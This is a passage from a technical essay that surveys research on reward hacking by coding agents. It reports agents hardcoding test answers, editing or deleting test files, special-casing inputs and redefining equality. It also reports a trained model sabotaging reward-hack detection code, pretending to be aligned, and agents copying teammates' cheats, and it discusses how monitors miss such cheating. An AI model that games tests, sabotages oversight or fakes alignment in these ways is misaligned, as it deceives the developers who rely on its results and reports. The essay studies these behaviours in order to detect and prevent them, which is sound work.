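All three wrong programs earn a reward of 1, so GRPO reinforces them equally. A new test at 100 rejects the ordinary mistake but accepts the fitted program, which is correct at that input. A new test at 300 does the reverse. Neither test catches interference if the agent can edit it too, so the developer has to prevent the agent from changing the tests or the software that runs them.

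Real programs don't always fit one of these groups. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes heuristic solutions, such as a program that computes the correct answer for small inputs and returns 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. The paper classes such solutions as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, since they may be the best the agent could do.

### What gives a hack away

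Gabor and colleagues tested several ways of detecting hacks on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem statement, a file for its solution, some of the tests and the script that ran them, and it could edit everything. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. People reviewed the solutions that an automatic check had flagged. On 145 problems, the tests matched the statement:

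| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| hardcoded answers to tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| changed the tests or the script | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

A gap between visible and held-out test results, which many developers look for, was a poor guide to reward hacking here. By the paper's percentages, only nine of the 435 solutions passed every visible test and then failed a held-out one. Four of these were honest mistakes, three were heuristics and two had hardcoded answers. Checking for a gap would also miss other hacks, because most of Claude Code's hardcoded programs failed even the visible tests and three of its heuristics passed every test.

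The size of the gap was more informative. Each honest program failed only one held-out test, usually because it missed an edge case or ran too slowly. A program that only stores the visible answers should fail most new tests, so a developer who suspects this can run the program on new ordinary inputs like the visible ones. The honest discount program would pass nearly all of these tests.

Comparing the test files before and after a run reveals edits, but an edit does not prove reward hacking. Gemini sometimes deleted the test files after its solution had passed, and the solution was correct each time. Gabor and colleagues suspect it had learned to clean up when it finished.

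Reading the program for special-cased inputs worked best. As a judge, GPT-5 read each problem statement and solution. On these 145 problems, it raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But there were only 12 confirmed cases, and the reviewers couldn't read most of the unflagged solutions.

The agent's written reasoning can also help distinguish reward hacking from mistakes. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function used in the evaluation. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), 72% of the hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The other 28% did not, so the absence of a rationale is weak evidence of honesty.

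An increase during training in wrong answers that pass the tests is another sign of reward hacking. A shortcut that works on many tasks can spread, as the trigger word "python" did in the arithmetic experiments. The rate must also be measured before training starts, because a model may already make the mistakes that the tests reward, as the untrained models in Chuyifei Zhang's experiment did.

### When the tests contradict the statement

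The other nine problems in *EvilGenie* had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex hardcoded answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. For some of these problems, the expected output was an arbitrary choice among several valid ones, so an agent could hardly pass without hardcoding it or changing the tests. The difference is large, though the sample is only nine problems.

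*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that no program can both pass them and follow the statement. In the one-off version, a single expected value changes, for example from 2 to 3. In the conflicting version, the original test stays and a second test requires a different result for the same input. The agent has instructions to follow the statement and leave the tests alone, so any pass is a violation, and nobody has to judge the agent's intentions.

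Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers removed any alteration that still let the original fix or an empty patch pass. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not run the same check on LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for its problems.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. It passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. GPT-5 may have passed more of the one-off SWE-bench tasks than the conflicting ones because a single odd value can look like a genuine requirement, whereas two contradictory tests can't both be right.

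On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases, redefined when two values count as equal, or made a function return different results on successive calls.

Small changes to the setting had large effects:

- **Instructions:** on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. On SWE-bench, a similar change only lowered its rate from 66% to 54%.
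- **A way out:** letting the agent flag a task for a person and stop cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.
- **Access to the tests:** hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Read-only tests kept the scores up and prevented edits, but not special cases.
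- **Repeated attempts:** averaged over all models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

A synthetic item with a shared mistake in its tests is an impossible task that nobody intended. If the discount item's test expects 90 for an order of exactly 100, a program can earn the reward only by breaking the stated rule. Suppose seven of eight programs follow the statement and fail, while the eighth adds a special case for 100 and passes. The eighth program gets the largest possible advantage because it is the only one that passes. So a wrong expected value both penalizes correct programs and rewards special-casing, which the model can use on other items.

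Hiding the tests gives less protection in training than in a single evaluation, because the model attempts the same item many times and the rewards gradually reveal what it takes to pass. The developer can use the better prompts from *ImpossibleBench* in training, but still needs to reward an agent that stops and correctly reports a flawed test. Otherwise GRPO will train the agent not to report them.

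The altered tasks can also be used to test a monitor, because every passing attempt is known to be a cheat. Model-based monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. The judge's excellent results in *EvilGenie* came from short programs and may not carry over to changes across a whole repository.

### Rates in late 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios. The result is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports more of the ranking:

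| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order among the best models is uncertain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test also covers behavior other than gaming a grader. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using. These figures therefore don't measure the share of coding rewards that a model would earn by hacking.

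Recent models still cheat often in some settings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. A developer who writes "make all tests pass" in a task prompt may create much the same condition.

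Any cheating rate that depends on a monitor may be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute treats the cheating its monitor finds in cybersecurity evaluations as a lower bound. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in terminal tasks, so that an agent leaves a detectable trace when it takes one. A developer could plant a few in a training set's held-out tasks to see whether the model takes them more often as training continues. This would not detect the use of any other shortcuts.

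### Effects beyond the coding tasks

A model that learns to hack coding tasks may behave worse elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a pretrained model about possible hacks through additional training documents or prompts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production and that were vulnerable to those hacks.

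The model learned to hack, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

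Preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting each helped. The last measure, called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still hacked almost all the time.

These experiments show what can happen once a model hacks regularly, but not how often a typical dataset would lead to regular hacking, because the researchers chose vulnerable environments and gave the model knowledge of the hacks. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the wider effects depend on the model treating the behaviour as forbidden. If so, rewarding a model for an honest boundary error should be much less dangerous than rewarding it for editing a test, though MacDiarmid and colleagues didn't compare the two.

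Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to favour what its grader prefers in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from one training run that included no safety training. They gave each checkpoint the belief that its grader preferred one behaviour and its users or developers another, then observed which it chose. Checkpoints from later in the run favoured the grader's preference more.

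In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical framework to predict that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick for one item helps only when that item comes up, but working out what the grader will accept can help on all of them. The prediction suggests that exploitable tests spread over many kinds of task could do more harm than the same number in one kind. It doesn't mean dataset developers should avoid variety, which they usually want for good reasons.

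Hacks can also spread without any training. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and most also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". On a new problem with no recorded submissions, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. A pipeline that shows agents earlier solutions should therefore remove the hacked ones rather than just mark them as failures.

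### The case against any fixed reward

The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward can stay sound as a model improves. Tests only approximate what the task's author wants. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whatever the tests reward, even where that differs from the author's intention, and a stronger model finds more of these differences. The developer must therefore keep improving the verifier along with the model.

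The team wants a verifier to scale to large training runs, be faithful to the author's intention, and stay robust when a model is optimized to satisfy it. They argue that most existing methods meet only two of these requirements. Unit tests scale well and are fairly robust but check little of the intention, while human experts are faithful and robust but too expensive.

Their main evidence comes from training a model called Qwen-Turbo on repository tasks. They had already removed later commits from each project's history and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. They then reviewed what the agent did in each attempt. In the training data, 60.0% of all attempts passed. The agent looked up a ready-made solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those passed. When it tampered with the evaluation software, only 41.5% of attempts passed.

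These differences don't measure how much each behaviour helped. An agent may tamper with the evaluation only after honest attempts have failed, in which case the pass rate would be low even if tampering sometimes worked. All the correlations between behaviour and success were weak.

The team then added a monitor that reviewed the whole record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. At intervals, an agent examined new attempts and added recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list. These are the averages over three SWE-bench variants, with the last row calculated from the other two:

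| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| passed, nothing flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| passed, but flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| all passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. Late in that run, the pass rate stayed high while the rate of unflagged passes fell sharply, so flagged passes made up a growing share of the total. Zhang didn't find this growth over training in smaller models on short problems.

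The improvement is large, but the monitor used in training was also used to classify passes as clean. If the model had learned shortcuts that the monitor missed, passes that relied on them would count as clean too. Human review or a separate monitor would give a better estimate. Some flagged patches may also have been correct, so 40.2% could understate the unmonitored model's ability.

The experiment also doesn't test the central claim directly, because it compares an updated monitor with no monitor and so can't show whether a fixed one would have worked as well. An experiment with web pages doesn't test the claim directly either. When a model judge scored screenshots and source code, the model in training learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser kept the length stable and led to better test scores. This shows that one fixed reward can be much harder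 to exploit than another.

Some fixed rewards are adequate. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a correct verifier accepted only right answers, so a stronger model had no error to find. Some small programs can also be checked completely. The Qwen team's argument is much more convincing for repository tasks, or for invented exercises with a short description and a few tests, though I would treat it as a practical rule for such tasks rather than a law. The tests in a synthetic dataset usually date from before training, so a developer should periodically try to exploit them with the current model instead of relying on an audit by an earlier one.

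The Qwen team also tried replacing tests with an agent that inspects a whole repository and scores it. Early versions of the agent often read the code without running it, sometimes repaired bugs before scoring, and sometimes excused failing tests. With better instructions, the share of tasks on which it picked the best of up to four repositories rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. Adding more detail to the instructions then lowered it to 59.6%.

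In one experiment, the same model wrote the repositories and judged them. Fine-tuning on 9,139 examples it had approved gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random sample of the same size. Fine-tuning on all 19,050 examples, without filtering, gave 24.8. So the model's judgments were of some use in selecting examples, but training on about twice as much unfiltered data worked better.

### Gaps in tests from the model's own family

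A model in training might find gaps in the tests more easily if its own family wrote them. No experiment seems to have tested this directly. *ImpossibleBench* used tests that Claude Sonnet 4 had altered, and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks about as often as GPT-5 and o3 did. But those tests contained contradictions rather than gaps, so the result is barely relevant here.

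Ordinary mistakes seem likely to pass tests written by the same model family more often than tests written by another family, because a model that overlooks a case in its program may also overlook it in its tests. But the other family's tests may be weaker overall, as they were in Sion and April's experiment, which could cancel the difference.

Who wrote the tests may matter less for deliberate hacks than for ordinary mistakes. An agent that can edit the test files can do so whoever wrote them, and one that can see the tests can write special cases for them. If the tests are hidden, a shared model family might matter, if a model can guess which inputs another model from its family would choose.

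A suitable experiment would have two families, A and B, each write programs and tests for the same problems. Independent tests and human reviewers would identify the wrong programs. If w_AB is the share of A's wrong programs that B's tests accept, the average own-family advantage is

$$\frac{w_{AA} + w_{BB} - w_{AB} - w_{BA}}{2}$$

Suppose A's wrong programs pass A's tests 12% of the time and B's tests 9% of the time, while B's wrong programs pass A's tests 8% of the time and B's tests 11% of the time. The average advantage on a family's own tests is (12 + 11 − 9 − 8) / 2, or 3 percentage points. Comparing all four combinations prevents a family from appearing to have an advantage just because its tests are weaker or its mistakes subtler. The researchers should calculate the figure separately for honest mistakes and for fitted programs, and recalculate both after reinforcement learning, which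 could have increased a small initial advantage.
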